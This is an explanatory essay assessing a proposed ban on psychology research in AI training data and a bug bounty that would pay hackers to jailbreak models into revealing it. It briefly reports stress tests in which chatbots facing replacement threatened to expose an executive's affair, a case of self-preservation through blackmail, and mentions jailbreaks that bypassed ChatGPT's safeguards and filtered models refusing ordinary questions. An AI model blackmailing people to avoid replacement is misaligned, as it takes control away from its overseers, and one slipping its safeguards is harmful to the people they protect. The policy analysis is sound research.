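# Bug bounties for finding banned psychological material in AI training data

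## The proposed ban and the bounty meant to enforce it

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report a defined kind of flaw in a product. Software companies run bounties for security holes, and the large AI developers now run them for weaknesses in their own systems. In *Here’s How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, Skladany (2025), a law professor at Penn State Dickinson Law, called on lawmakers to bar behavioural economics and neuroscience research from AI training data, so that models learn less about how to manipulate people. He suggested that one way to enforce the ban would be to pay hackers who get a model to reveal the forbidden material.

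The magazine Noema published the essay on 20 November 2025. It seems to have drawn no published reply, and the only other notice of it appears to be a short item from his employer, Penn State Dickinson Law, titled *Professor Martin Skladany proposes 'Datarails' as a new AI safety measure*. Nobody appears to have set up such a bounty, so the closest evidence for judging the idea comes from existing AI bounties, research on extracting training text from models, and enforcement schemes in other fields.

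### How a model learns, and where a rule can act

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first gather text, much of it from the internet. They clean it by deleting duplicates, and can also remove private or dangerous material. During pre-training, the model works through the text, usually by predicting the next word, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers then refine the model with further training and build it into a product, which may add web access and filters.

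A single document usually has a slight influence on a model's weights. Models can repeat some passages nearly word for word, but a finished model contains no list of the books it learned from, so nobody can search it for a title.

A datarail, Skladany's term, is a rule that bars certain information from a model's training data. A guardrail limits what a trained model will output. For example, the developer may train the model to decline certain requests or add a filter that blocks certain answers. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer its safeguards are meant to block.

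Skladany's case against relying on guardrails begins with jailbreaks. He cites safety tests in which chatbots gave researchers bomb-making instructions with the commercial safeguards off, and a hacker who claimed to have tricked ChatGPT into ignoring those safeguards. He reasons that the training data contained the instructions unless the chatbots worked them out from scratch. Developers cannot foresee every trick, so they end up in an expensive cycle of fixing new ones as they appear.

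He also argues that a filter can recognise a bomb recipe but will have much more trouble flagging a chatbot that shifts someone's opinions over time by mixing falsehoods into mostly factual answers. He thinks checking a dataset before training is far simpler than catching every bad output afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports part of this argument. Attacks on safeguards have become more difficult, but users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. The report recommends several layers of safeguards, and Skladany likewise proposes adding datarails to existing guardrails.

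### What the ban would cover

Skladany's ban would cover research from behavioural economics, which studies how people's real choices depart from those of a perfectly rational agent. It would exclude work on framing effects (people choose differently when the same options are worded differently), loss aversion (a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases), anchoring (the first number people hear pulls their later estimates towards it), present bias (people favour immediate rewards), the endowment effect (people value a thing more once they own it), herd behaviour, choice overload and social normalization. The ban would also cover neuroscience research on how brain regions interact and on how time pressure, rewards and punishments affect decisions. Skladany expects lawmakers to add subjects as research advances, and names childhood development as a relatively uncontroversial one.

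Skladany fears that companies and governments, including foreign ones, will use AI to change what people believe and value. Video game designers already build compulsion loops, which are endless series of actions that trigger a neurochemical reward, with bonuses at unpredictable intervals so that players do not get used to them. Skladany does not want AI systems to be trained on the research behind such loops.

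His opening example fits the argument less well. In stress tests by the AI developer Anthropic, chatbots with access to an executive's emails learned that they would be replaced, and often threatened to expose the executive's affair. They knew about the affair from an email, and a model can learn what blackmail is from crime novels, which the ban would not cover.

Skladany allows for two exceptions. He writes that a case can be made for using the material in limited systems for medical and public health research. Specialised educational tools could also use it, provided a firewall separates them from other AI programs, the internet and other training data. He does not say who would grant an exemption or whether the public could look it up. This matters for a bounty because someone who finds banned material in a model would have to know whether that model was exempt.

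The worry behind the proposal predates the essay. In early 2019, in *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar of the AI company DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute urged AI safety researchers to put more effort into systems that do not model people. They argued that a system with an accurate picture of human psychology is close to one that uses the picture to manipulate, and that people who check its work have less reason to trust a result that merely looks good to them. They conceded that such models are difficult to avoid, because even the design of a city's transit system is hard to specify without some picture of its riders.

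Their idea would also withhold more information about people than a datarail would. Kumar and Garrabrant thought an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world was much less likely to form a picture of people than one trained on human text and video. A datarail removes textbooks on persuasion but leaves nearly everything else people have written, including accounts of how they flatter, sell to and cheat one another. Skladany admits that a model might rediscover the banned insights from such material, but doesn't think this excuses developers from acting now.

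### The enforcement list

Skladany discusses domestic enforcement only briefly. The law could require developers to verify that their training data contain none of the banned research, submit documentation of how they kept it out, and disclose a random sample of the data for inspection. Governments could try to jailbreak models to learn whether they hold "any behavioral economics or neuroscience content". The last proposal is bounties for "white hat hackers who successfully attempt to do the same". White-hat hackers look for flaws in good faith and report them, and those who take part in a bounty with permission are called bounty hunters.

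The bounty proposal consists of that one sentence. It leaves nearly all of the design open, including who pays, what counts as success and what happens to the developer afterwards.

The few details the proposal does specify cause problems. A jailbreak is needed only when a model refuses to answer, and today's chatbots will explain loss aversion to anyone who asks, so a hunter could collect the bounty without any hacking. That might change under a ban, because a developer that had secretly kept the material could train its model to refuse questions about it, and a jailbreak would then expose the hidden material. But a model whose developer had obeyed the ban might still have picked up the term from a newspaper column, and if "any" content counts, that developer would fail the test too.

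Ordinary bounties avoid this kind of confusion because the company announces in advance which products and flaws it will pay for. A hunter privately reports a flaw with the steps to reproduce it, and the company confirms the report, pays the hunter and fixes the flaw. According to *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021), the practice grew out of an antagonistic relationship between vendors and outside security researchers. Bounties gave the researchers money and gave the vendors time to deal with a flaw before it became public. In 2021 Twitter offered bounties to researchers who could identify bias in its image-cropping algorithm.

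Existing AI bounties are narrow. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including channels run by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and found that reporters often struggle to tell what a given channel accepts. Google, for example, divides prompt attacks into four categories, accepts three of them in its vulnerability programme and directs content violations elsewhere. The paper sorts accepted reports into vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents, and a banned text in a training set does not fit neatly into any of these.

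### Why a training-data violation is harder to report than a bug

Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using an AI system. An ordinary software bug is also a set of conditions that allow a policy to be violated. Suppose a web shop lets one customer read another's orders. The bounty hunter writes down the steps, and the shop's engineers follow them and see the other customer's orders, so they don't have to infer that the flaw exists. After they change the code, they follow the steps again and the orders no longer appear.

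Someone breaches a datarail by putting a forbidden paper into a dataset, perhaps a year before the model's release. Hunters normally cannot see the dataset, so they have to infer from how the model behaves today whether a breach occurred. A chatbot that gives a good account of anchoring may have learned it from a banned journal article or a student's blog, or may have found a web page while answering. Even if the developer's engineers repeat the hunter's prompt and get the same answer, the two sides can still disagree about where it came from.

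Repair also differs from repair in a software bounty, where the goal is a quick patch. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) distinguishes patching a vulnerability from remediating it, which can also mean taking the system out of service, and from mitigating it, which makes exploitation rarer or less harmful but leaves the vulnerability in place. A developer who answers a hunter's report with a new guardrail has only mitigated the problem. The model stops giving the answer that pointed to the banned text, but the text still influences the weights, and the next hunter has less evidence to work with.

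The thorough remedy is to clean the dataset and train the model again. Skladany expects developers to say it is nearly impossible to make their chatbots unlearn the material, and dismisses this as "a smoke screen". He accepts that retraining takes a lot of resources but considers it "both possible and necessary". It is possible, but he gives no figure for the cost, and given what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says about pre-training, a regulator would need very firm proof before ordering a developer to repeat it. Some breaches could not be undone, because a developer cannot recall copies of a model whose weights it has released for anyone to download. Retraining would then help only with the next version.

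A bounty could still be useful. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) warns that the limitations of AI systems are not perfectly analogous to security vulnerabilities, but it says a bounty can be worth paying even when no fix is ready, because users benefit from accurate documentation of the problem. A confirmed breach would likewise give regulators and the public information they could not easily get otherwise.

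The developer, however, may not want to know whether its training data contains banned material. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, organisations may prefer not to learn of vulnerabilities in their AI systems, partly because such flaws attract so much attention. A legal ban would increase that reluctance, since every confirmed report would be evidence of an offence. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) raised the question of whether governments, charities or other third parties could offer bounties where vendors are unwilling or unable to.

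### What a working programme would need

A designer would need seven things to turn Skladany's sentence into a programme. The first is a rule that outsiders can test. "Behavioural economics research" would have to become a list of works, or a description exact enough for two strangers to agree on whether a text falls under it. The programme also needs a standard of proof that sets how strongly a model's behaviour must point to a banned text and how often the programme may wrongly accuse a developer. It must define which models hunters may test, what kind of access they get, and what they must bring back. The reward must pay enough for skilled work without attracting large numbers of worthless reports.

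Someone other than the developer should judge those reports, because the developer could lose a model if a report is upheld. Hunters also need protection, because a company may treat jailbreaking as a breach of its terms and close their accounts or sue them. Finally, the bounty needs a sanction behind it, since a developer that loses nothing when a report proves true has little reason to spend months retraining.

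## Writing a ban that outsiders can test

Lawmakers could ban specific documents from training data, ban a whole subject, or ban models that have a certain ability, such as scoring above a set mark on a psychology test. Skladany does not choose one of these. He wants policymakers to list the forbidden data, but he describes the list's contents by subject, and he would have governments check compliance by seeing what a model reveals.

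The choice determines what a hunter has to show. Under a document list, the hunter must show that a particular work was in the training data. A good explanation of the work's ideas from the model is not enough. The hunter would need either extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce passages nearly word for word, or membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given text was in the training data.

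A subject ban covers any text on the subject, so the hunter does not have to identify which text the model learned from. The best evidence is something the model could not have inferred on its own. It might infer from ordinary writing that people hate losing things, but it could hardly infer that economists call this "loss aversion". If a model uses the term correctly without web access, the term was almost certainly in its training data. The hunter still has to show that it appeared there in a forbidden kind of text.

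An ability ban requires much less of the hunter, who only has to give the model the test and report the score. The programme's staff then repeat the test to confirm the result, as engineers repeat the steps in an ordinary bug report. But an ability ban is not a rule about training data. A developer could use every forbidden paper and still comply if the model scored badly, or break the ban without using any of them if the model learned enough from novels and news to score well.

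### Loss aversion under each version

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made loss aversion famous with a 1979 paper on how people choose between gambles. In a 1992 paper, they estimated that the median participant weighed a loss about 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size. Such a person would risk losing $100 on a coin toss only if the possible win were roughly twice as large. Textbooks, journalists and marketing consultants have repeated the finding ever since.

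| Where loss aversion appears | Does a document list catch it? | Does a subject ban catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Kahneman and Tversky's papers | Yes, if the list names them | Yes |
| A textbook chapter on decision-making | Only if the list names the textbook | Yes, if teaching material counts as research |
| A newspaper column that explains the term | No, in practice | Unclear, because the column reports research but is not research |
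| A marketing guide that advises telling customers what they stand to lose, without using the term | Only if the list names the guide | Unclear, and a keyword search would miss it |
| A novel about a gambler who keeps playing to win back his losses | No | No |

The document list is the clearest test but catches the least, because a developer could delete both papers and keep a hundred textbooks that summarise them. The subject ban catches far more, but two honest people could read the marketing guide and disagree about whether the ban covers it. The idea is also old enough that a subject ban could cover Adam Smith, who wrote in 1759 that people suffer more from a fall in their circumstances than they enjoy a rise. Few lawmakers would want to remove his work from a training set.

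Under an ability ban, testers judge only the result and not any of these sources, so the choice of questions matters a great deal. Suppose a tester describes a shop that can call the same price difference a cash discount or a card surcharge, and asks which label will annoy customers more. A model trained only on fiction and news might well answer correctly. Correctly giving the name of the effect, or the 1992 estimate, is better evidence that the model was trained on material about the subject, but a newspaper column could have supplied either answer.

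Current models would fail any such test even without a jailbreak. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 5, the top mark, on the Advanced Placement psychology exam, which American high-school students take for college credit. The older GPT-3.5 got the same mark, and models have become far more capable since. The exam covers much more than the subjects Skladany would ban, so a regulator would have to write its own questions. But there is little reason to expect models to score lower on loss aversion than on psychology as a whole. If a subject or ability ban covered existing models, hunters could claim a bounty on every major chatbot on the first day.

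### China's limits on training data

Skladany cites Chinese internet censorship as evidence that removing a whole subject is feasible. He says it removes discussions of restricted concepts such as Tiananmen Square, as well as sensitive terms. China's detailed rules on what may go into AI training data require less than his example suggests.

An early version is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, China's national committee on cybersecurity standards. The committee's October 2023 draft told developers to blacklist any source with more than 5% illegal or inappropriate content, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*. The 5% limit is also in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect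 on 1 November 2025.

Under the standard, developers sample each source, such as a website domain, data supplier or open dataset, before and after collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content proves illegal or "unhealthy", the developer may not train on that source. Developers must then filter everything they keep, using keywords, human spot checks or classifiers (models that sort text into categories).

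An appendix describes how to check the result. Assessors draw at least 4,000 items at random for each type of data, such as text or images, and inspect them by hand. At least 96% must be clean, so a text dataset can pass the manual check with 160 bad items in a sample of 4,000. Assessors also run automatic checks on at least a tenth of the data, with a pass mark of 98%.

In a datarail with the same limits, the 5% limit would exclude the website of a behavioural economics journal, where nearly every page is forbidden, but not a newspaper's website on which one article in a thousand explains loss aversion. Random sampling also works badly for rare material. If one document in 10,000 is forbidden, a sample of 4,000 has about a two-in-three chance of containing none. An inspector who wanted a 95% chance of finding at least one would have to check about 30,000. Skladany's proposal that developers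 disclose a random sample of their data has the same weakness.

All these checks require access to the dataset, which hunters lack. Outsiders could come closer to running the standard's tests of a model's answers. The developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk and updates it at least monthly. Assessors ask the model at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of those risks. Assessors also test refusals with two banks of at least 500 questions each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer.

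A datarail programme could borrow tests for excessive refusals. If a model refused questions about how people choose, and also refused harmless questions on neighbouring topics, its developer might be hiding forbidden material, and the programme would have reason to investigate.

The 31 risks include incitement to subvert state power, age discrimination and the disclosure of trade secrets, but not manipulation. The closest is endangering another person's physical or mental health. It is also uncertain how strictly the authorities apply the standard. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the American research centre that translated it, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given fierce competition in the Chinese AI industry.

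China addressed manipulation in April 2026, in rules for AI services that offer continuous emotional interaction, such as companion chatbots. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026), Article 8 forbids providers from using emotional manipulation to induce unreasonable decisions that harm users' rights. Article 10 forbids them from making control of users' psychology a goal of the service. Article 11, on training data, requires lawful sources, conformity with "core socialist values", cleaning, labelling and regular inspection, but does not mention manipulation or psychological research. It also calls for developers to make their data more diverse, which is in tension with removing whole subjects.

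*China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Latham & Watkins, suggests that providers check training data as one way to avoid the content that Article 8 forbids. A provider could respond by removing persuasion manuals, but Article 11 does not require it to. The rules also exclude work assistants, educational tools and question-answering services that involve no continuous emotional interaction, so they do not cover much of what people use general chatbots for.

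### Why Article 5 gives hunters little to test

The European Union also regulates manipulation without restricting what a model learns. The EU AI Act's *Article 5* bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator, describes these conditions as cumulative, so a practice that fails to meet one of them does not breach the ban. A separate clause covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

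Skladany understates how far the Act goes. He describes it as banning subliminal messages, but the final text also covers manipulation that people notice but cannot resist. He also reads one of its explanatory notes, the European Commission's *Recital 29*, as permitting compulsion loops that do not cause significant harm. The recital does not mention compulsion loops, and it covers harms that build up over time, so the ban might apply to a game that slowly drained a player's savings.

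He is right, however, that the Act does not restrict the research a model learns from. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain that the Act does not cover research, testing or development before a system reaches the market. Developers may experiment with techniques that would count as manipulative in a consumer product. Article 5 does not stop a developer from training a chatbot on everything Kahneman and Tversky wrote. Before releasing it, the developer must take proportionate measures, such as safe design and technical safeguards, to prevent harmful manipulation.

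To prove a breach of this ban, a hunter would need evidence that the system distorts real decisions and is likely to do significant harm, which probably means running an experiment with human participants. Getting a chatbot to explain loss aversion would not be enough. A year after the ban took effect in February 2025, no authority had announced any enforcement action under Article 5, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026).

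A 2026 amendment to Article 5, which applies from 2 December 2026, comes closer to an ability ban. It bans AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, explains that a provider can break this rule unintentionally. A provider does so if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design, training or capabilities, without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

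Lawmakers could copy that wording for an ability ban on psychology, and hunters can meet the "reproducible" standard. But the provider escapes liability if its safeguards are good enough, and Skladany considers such guardrails insufficient on their own. The ban would have to state whether an ability still counts when a guardrail normally blocks it. If it does, hunters need jailbreaks to find it. Otherwise, developers can comply without removing anything from their data.

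### Exceptions

Article 5 regulates what a system does, so lawmakers could make exceptions for particular uses. The European Commission's recital allows lawful psychological treatment, for example with the patient's explicit consent, and ordinary advertising that complies with the law. The same model can be used lawfully to help treat a phobia and unlawfully to pressure a customer. A datarail takes effect before anyone uses the model, so it has to either exempt the whole model or not exempt it at all.

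A public health agency that wants to use loss aversion to word vaccination reminders can keep an exempt model for its own staff. Education is harder to accommodate, because an economics student who asks an ordinary chatbot about loss aversion would have to switch to a separate tool behind Skladany's proposed firewall.

Material related to therapy is hard to classify under a ban. Clinical psychology is not on Skladany's list, but research on how rewards and punishments affect decisions overlaps with research on addiction and depression. Some of that knowledge protects users. China's 2026 rules, as translated by Geopolitechs, require companion services to soothe users who show extreme emotions and encourage them to seek help. A ban that made models worse at recognising distress would make such a duty harder to meet.

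Skladany does not discuss research on detecting manipulation, which may need the banned literature most. *Regulating AI* (Zhong, 2024) draws on cognitive psychology and behavioural economics to identify three subliminal and five manipulative techniques that AI systems might use, partly to help people detect them. A model that screens chatbot conversations for these techniques would probably benefit from the same sources. The case for exempting such a model is strong, but anyone who stole it would have the kind of system the ban aims to prevent.

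Hunters need a public register of any exemptions lawmakers grant. It should identify each exempt model by version and name the products that may use it. Otherwise a developer could pass psychology questions from an ordinary chatbot to an exempt model, and a hunter would not know whether the answers showed a breach.

### The threshold, the cut-off date and the public list

A ban can set a limit on a model's test score instead of prohibiting "any" forbidden content. A model that guesses on 100 four-option questions will average 25 correct answers and will score 40 or more less than once in a thousand tries. A limit of 40 would therefore seldom fail a model for lucky guesses, but a large bounty could attract thousands of tries, so the programme should repeat any failed test with fresh questions.

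The harder problem is that a useful model does not answer at random, so it might score above 40 through common sense even if it had never seen the forbidden research. To set a fair ceiling, the regulator would have to know how a model without that research scores, which would require someone to filter a dataset and train one. Testing people who have never studied the subject would cost less but be a poorer guide, since no person has read as much as a model. The questions would also have to stay secret, or developers could train their models to get them wrong.

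A cut-off date determines which models the ban covers. Cooley notes that the EU's new ban on sexual images does not exempt systems already on the market, while its rules for high-risk AI let a product already lawfully on sale continue until its design changes significantly. Since fully fixing a datarail breach means retraining the model, lawmakers would probably have to exempt existing models, and people could go on using those models for years.

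Developers could also use an old model to write training text for a new one, and that text could contain the forbidden ideas. China's rules already require companion services to assess the safety of such synthetic data when they train on it. A datarail would need to go further and treat a machine-written summary of a forbidden paper the same as one written by a person.

A public list lets bounty hunters and developers check for the same works. Each entry should identify a work and its edition, and state whether translations, abstracts and long quotations count. The list would need considerable upkeep, because behavioural economists publish new work all the time. Under the Chinese standard, developers should update their keyword lists, of at least 10,000 entries, every week. A public list also helps developers who want to evade the ban. They could delete the listed files and keep close paraphrases,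 or train the model not to repeat the listed passages.

For a bounty, the document list is still the best basis for the offence, because a hunter and a developer can at least agree on what the hunter has to prove. The rule might forbid developers to train a general-purpose model on any work that had been on the public list for at least 90 days before training began. The other two versions can support this rule. A definition of the banned subjects would limit what the regulator could add to the list. A test score above the ceiling would give the regulator grounds to inspect the training data, but would not prove a breach.

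Under this rule, the newspaper column and the novel would normally stay legal, and a model could still learn about loss aversion from both. Lawmakers who want to prevent that would need a subject or ability ban, which would bring more disputes over what counts and a greater risk of punishing developers who had tried to comply.

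## What removing the material would change in a model

A bounty hunter claims that a model gave an answer it could not have given if its developer had obeyed the ban, so whoever judges the claim has to know how a model trained without the banned material would have answered. Nobody appears to have removed psychology research from a modern training set, but researchers have removed parts of biology and medicine and measured the effect.

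### How filtering works

Data filtering removes chosen material from a dataset before a model is trained on it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce models without knowledge relevant to biological weapons. For safety, they used a stand-in for that knowledge, a set of fairly harmless facts from neighbouring research that an existing multiple-choice test covers.

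The researchers first used a language model to extract key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on the subject. A simple program then searched every document in the training data for those terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two and stayed in. In the full version of the method, the rest went to a classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, which selected the ones to remove. Because the keyword search had already cleared most of the data, the classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

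The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. For their strongest filter, they skipped the classifier and deleted every document containing two or more listed terms, or 8.42% of the pre-training documents. In a short final phase of training on more specialised text, the keyword list alone removed 9.36% of the documents, while the list and classifier together removed 4.96%. The classifier therefore cleared nearly half of the documents the list had flagged, even in a field with a technical vocabulary.

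The filter worked. Filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the test that hid the other answer options, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Ordinary multiple-choice questions were less reliable, because a model could score 46% on the original test by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. A regulator who set a ceiling of 40% on a psychology test would need to screen its questions in the same way, or a model could exceed the ceiling just by favouring long answers.

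### How long the ignorance lasts

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models for another 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. The models still did not match an unfiltered one, and they withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with safeguards added after training. This resistance matters most for models whose weights anyone can download and alter.

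The same resistance to retraining would be less useful for psychology, because anyone who wants to teach a model about loss aversion can use a textbook. O'Brien and colleagues expect good retraining text to be the main obstacle for an attacker, and they report that the datasets and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make.

Newer work also makes the resistance look less dependable. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes that missing information alone explains the resistance. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data of models with up to a billion weights, then retrained them on medical papers. Their largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model did. Predicting medical text is easier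 than answering expert questions, which probably explains much of the gap between the two results. Still, the *DETER* result suggests that a filtered model can quickly learn the general content of a subject.

As a second measure, Glarou and Jaggi took some of the documents they had filtered out and, at regular intervals during pre-training, adjusted the model's weights to make it worse at predicting them. The largest model then needed about 20 times as much retraining to catch up. A developer who did this with behavioural economics papers would breach a rule against training on any listed work, even though the aim was to reduce the model's knowledge of them. Lawmakers would therefore have to say whether training a model against a document counts as training on it.

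### What a filtered model does when asked

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared two ways of removing medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. One method deleted whole documents, and the other replaced only the medical words and phrases with a placeholder.

The finer method damaged medical ability far more than whole-document filtering did. An unfiltered model could match the largest model filtered this way on medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the training computation, compared with about one-thirtieth for whole-document filtering. Part of the reason is that models learn from short passages inside documents about something else. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from scattered phrases in English web pages. Behavioural economics also appears in short passages, such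 as a paragraph on anchoring in an article about house prices or a line on herd behaviour in a stock market report.

When Rathi and Radford asked the filtered models health questions, the models usually answered but mostly misused medical words. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Hunters can therefore expect a model to talk about loss aversion when asked, even if its training data was filtered as claimed. Only the content of the answer can count as evidence, and only after someone who knows the subject has checked it.

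Refusals are hard to interpret too. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse health questions and answer all others. The models with medical words removed learned this well, and refused health questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model with the same training, but the models with whole documents removed learned it badly, and refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. A programme that treats excessive refusals as a sign of hidden material would sometimes investigate developers who had removed that material.

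### Knowledge that arrives after training

Filtering the training data does not affect what a model reads later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for non-experts but easy for anyone who had the right scientific abstract. When the researchers put the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of the unwanted subject, prevented this, but it failed when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied a text.

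They add that a model with a search tool may give an attacker little extra help, since the attacker could run the same search. This doesn't apply to manipulation, because the person at risk is the one talking to the chatbot, and the chatbot can use what it looks up on them in its next reply. A shop could also paste a page on loss aversion into its chatbot's standing instructions. A datarail would not prevent this, because it covers only training data.

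The same gap could help with exceptions. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database that its model can consult only for trusted users. A public health agency could then use an ordinary filtered model with a licensed collection of behavioural research, and lawmakers would not have to exempt a whole model.

A bounty hunter's test is valid only if web search is off and the question doesn't contain the answer. If the hunter defines anchoring and then asks for examples, the model can work from that definition, so its answer doesn't show that it learned about anchoring in training.

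### Why psychology is harder to remove than biology

The keyword list worked in biology because few ordinary documents contain two terms from virology, whereas the vocabulary of behavioural economics is mostly everyday English. Words like "anchor", "frame", "loss" and "reward" appear in writing on many other subjects, so a list of them would flag a lot of harmless text and give the classifier much more to process. A list limited to phrases like "endowment effect" would avoid that problem but miss every text that describes the effect without naming it.

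The medical experiments are somewhat encouraging because medicine is also a broad subject that appears across the web. But the ban targets a behaviour as well as a body of knowledge. When earlier researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that the effect depends on what the filter targets. In their account, precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so deleting those documents removes the facts. A tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge, and a model may even need examples of it to learn to avoid it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

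A filter could probably remove some of the material on Skladany's list, such as Kahneman and Tversky's 1992 estimate of loss aversion, which is a precise fact. He also worries about chatbots that use guilt trips or play on users' fear of missing out. These habits of speech would be harder to filter out, because a model can learn them from soap operas, break-up letters and advertisements.

Developers would also have little existing filtering to build on. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one developer's filters, which remove duplicates, sexual content and personal data. The developer plans to add filters for individual harms but has not yet done so.

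### Working out what the filter removed

Even a perfect filter leaves hints behind. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can put such hints together. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance between known cities and a place called "City 50337". No statement gave the place's real name, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from it. When the researchers asked what City 50337 was, with none of the distances in the prompt, the model could answer that it was Paris. Across five hidden cities, it gave the right name 56% of the time.

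In other tasks, models worked out simple mathematical functions from examples of their results, and the bias of a coin from individual tosses. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) summarises a later experiment that is closer to psychology. Researchers trained models to always choose the riskier option, and some of the models then described themselves as risk-taking.

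Treutlein and colleagues called the ability unreliable and thought 2024 models were unlikely to show it in safety-relevant cases, which would require much more complex reasoning. Models have become far more capable since then. Loss aversion is also easier to infer than the identity of City 50337, although a model would still be unable to infer the bias's technical name or the 1992 estimate.

Skladany replies that developers should act anyway. That fairly answers someone who opposes any ban, but it doesn't help a bounty judge, who could punish an innocent developer for something its model learned without the banned material.

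A hunter would prove very little by showing that a model is itself prone to loss aversion. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) traces models' cognitive biases mainly to pre-training, but the biases do not reliably match human ones. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), seven models showed anchoring in the human direction, but framing affected them in the opposite way to people. All seven also leaned away from the human pattern on loss aversion, though the test had only five questions on it. These models presumably all had the research in their training data, and it did not make them behave like the people it studied.

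*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes a model that could give a rough idea of the baseline. The model, Talkie, has 13 billion weights and was trained only on English text published before 1930. Kahneman and Tversky had not been born by then, so the training text should not contain the phrase "loss aversion" in their sense. A regulator could put draft test questions to Talkie and discard any that it answers correctly. Talkie would be an imperfect guide because it also lacks everything else people have written since 1930, including most of the advertising and journalism that a filtered modern training set would keep.

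The table applies these findings to loss aversion. It assumes that the developer has filtered out research and textbooks but kept newspapers, fiction and advertising, and that web search is off. The answers are predictions based on the work on biology and medicine, since nobody has run the test for psychology.

| What the hunter asks | What an honestly filtered model would probably do | Value as evidence |
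|---|---|---|
| Why do people hold on to shares that have fallen? | Give a sensible answer drawn from news and fiction | None |
| Write a notice that makes customers afraid to miss a sale | Do it well, after reading thousands of advertisements | None |
| What do economists call the tendency to feel losses more than gains? | Sometimes give the right name, from a newspaper column | Weak |
| What ratio of losses to gains did the 1992 paper estimate? | Give a confident wrong number | Fairly strong if the model is right repeatedly |
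| Here is a definition of loss aversion. Give three examples. | Give three good examples | None |

Skladany is most worried about the requests near the top of the table, which an honest model and a dishonest one would answer in much the same way. The best evidence of a breach is academic trivia that would be of little use to a manipulator.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The ban is based on the assumption that psychology research makes models better at manipulating people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of what makes models persuasive. In it, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers measured each person's agreement with a statement before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

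The researchers told the models to use one of eight approaches. Models moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points when told simply to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when told to supply facts and evidence, which worked better than any other approach. Two methods from research on persuasion did worse than the simple instruction. They were moral reframing, which means arguing from the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on drawing out the listener's experiences. Neither is on Skladany's list, so this tests his ban only indirectly. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point.

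The number of checkable claims the model made mattered most, and each extra claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. The claims did not have to be true. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

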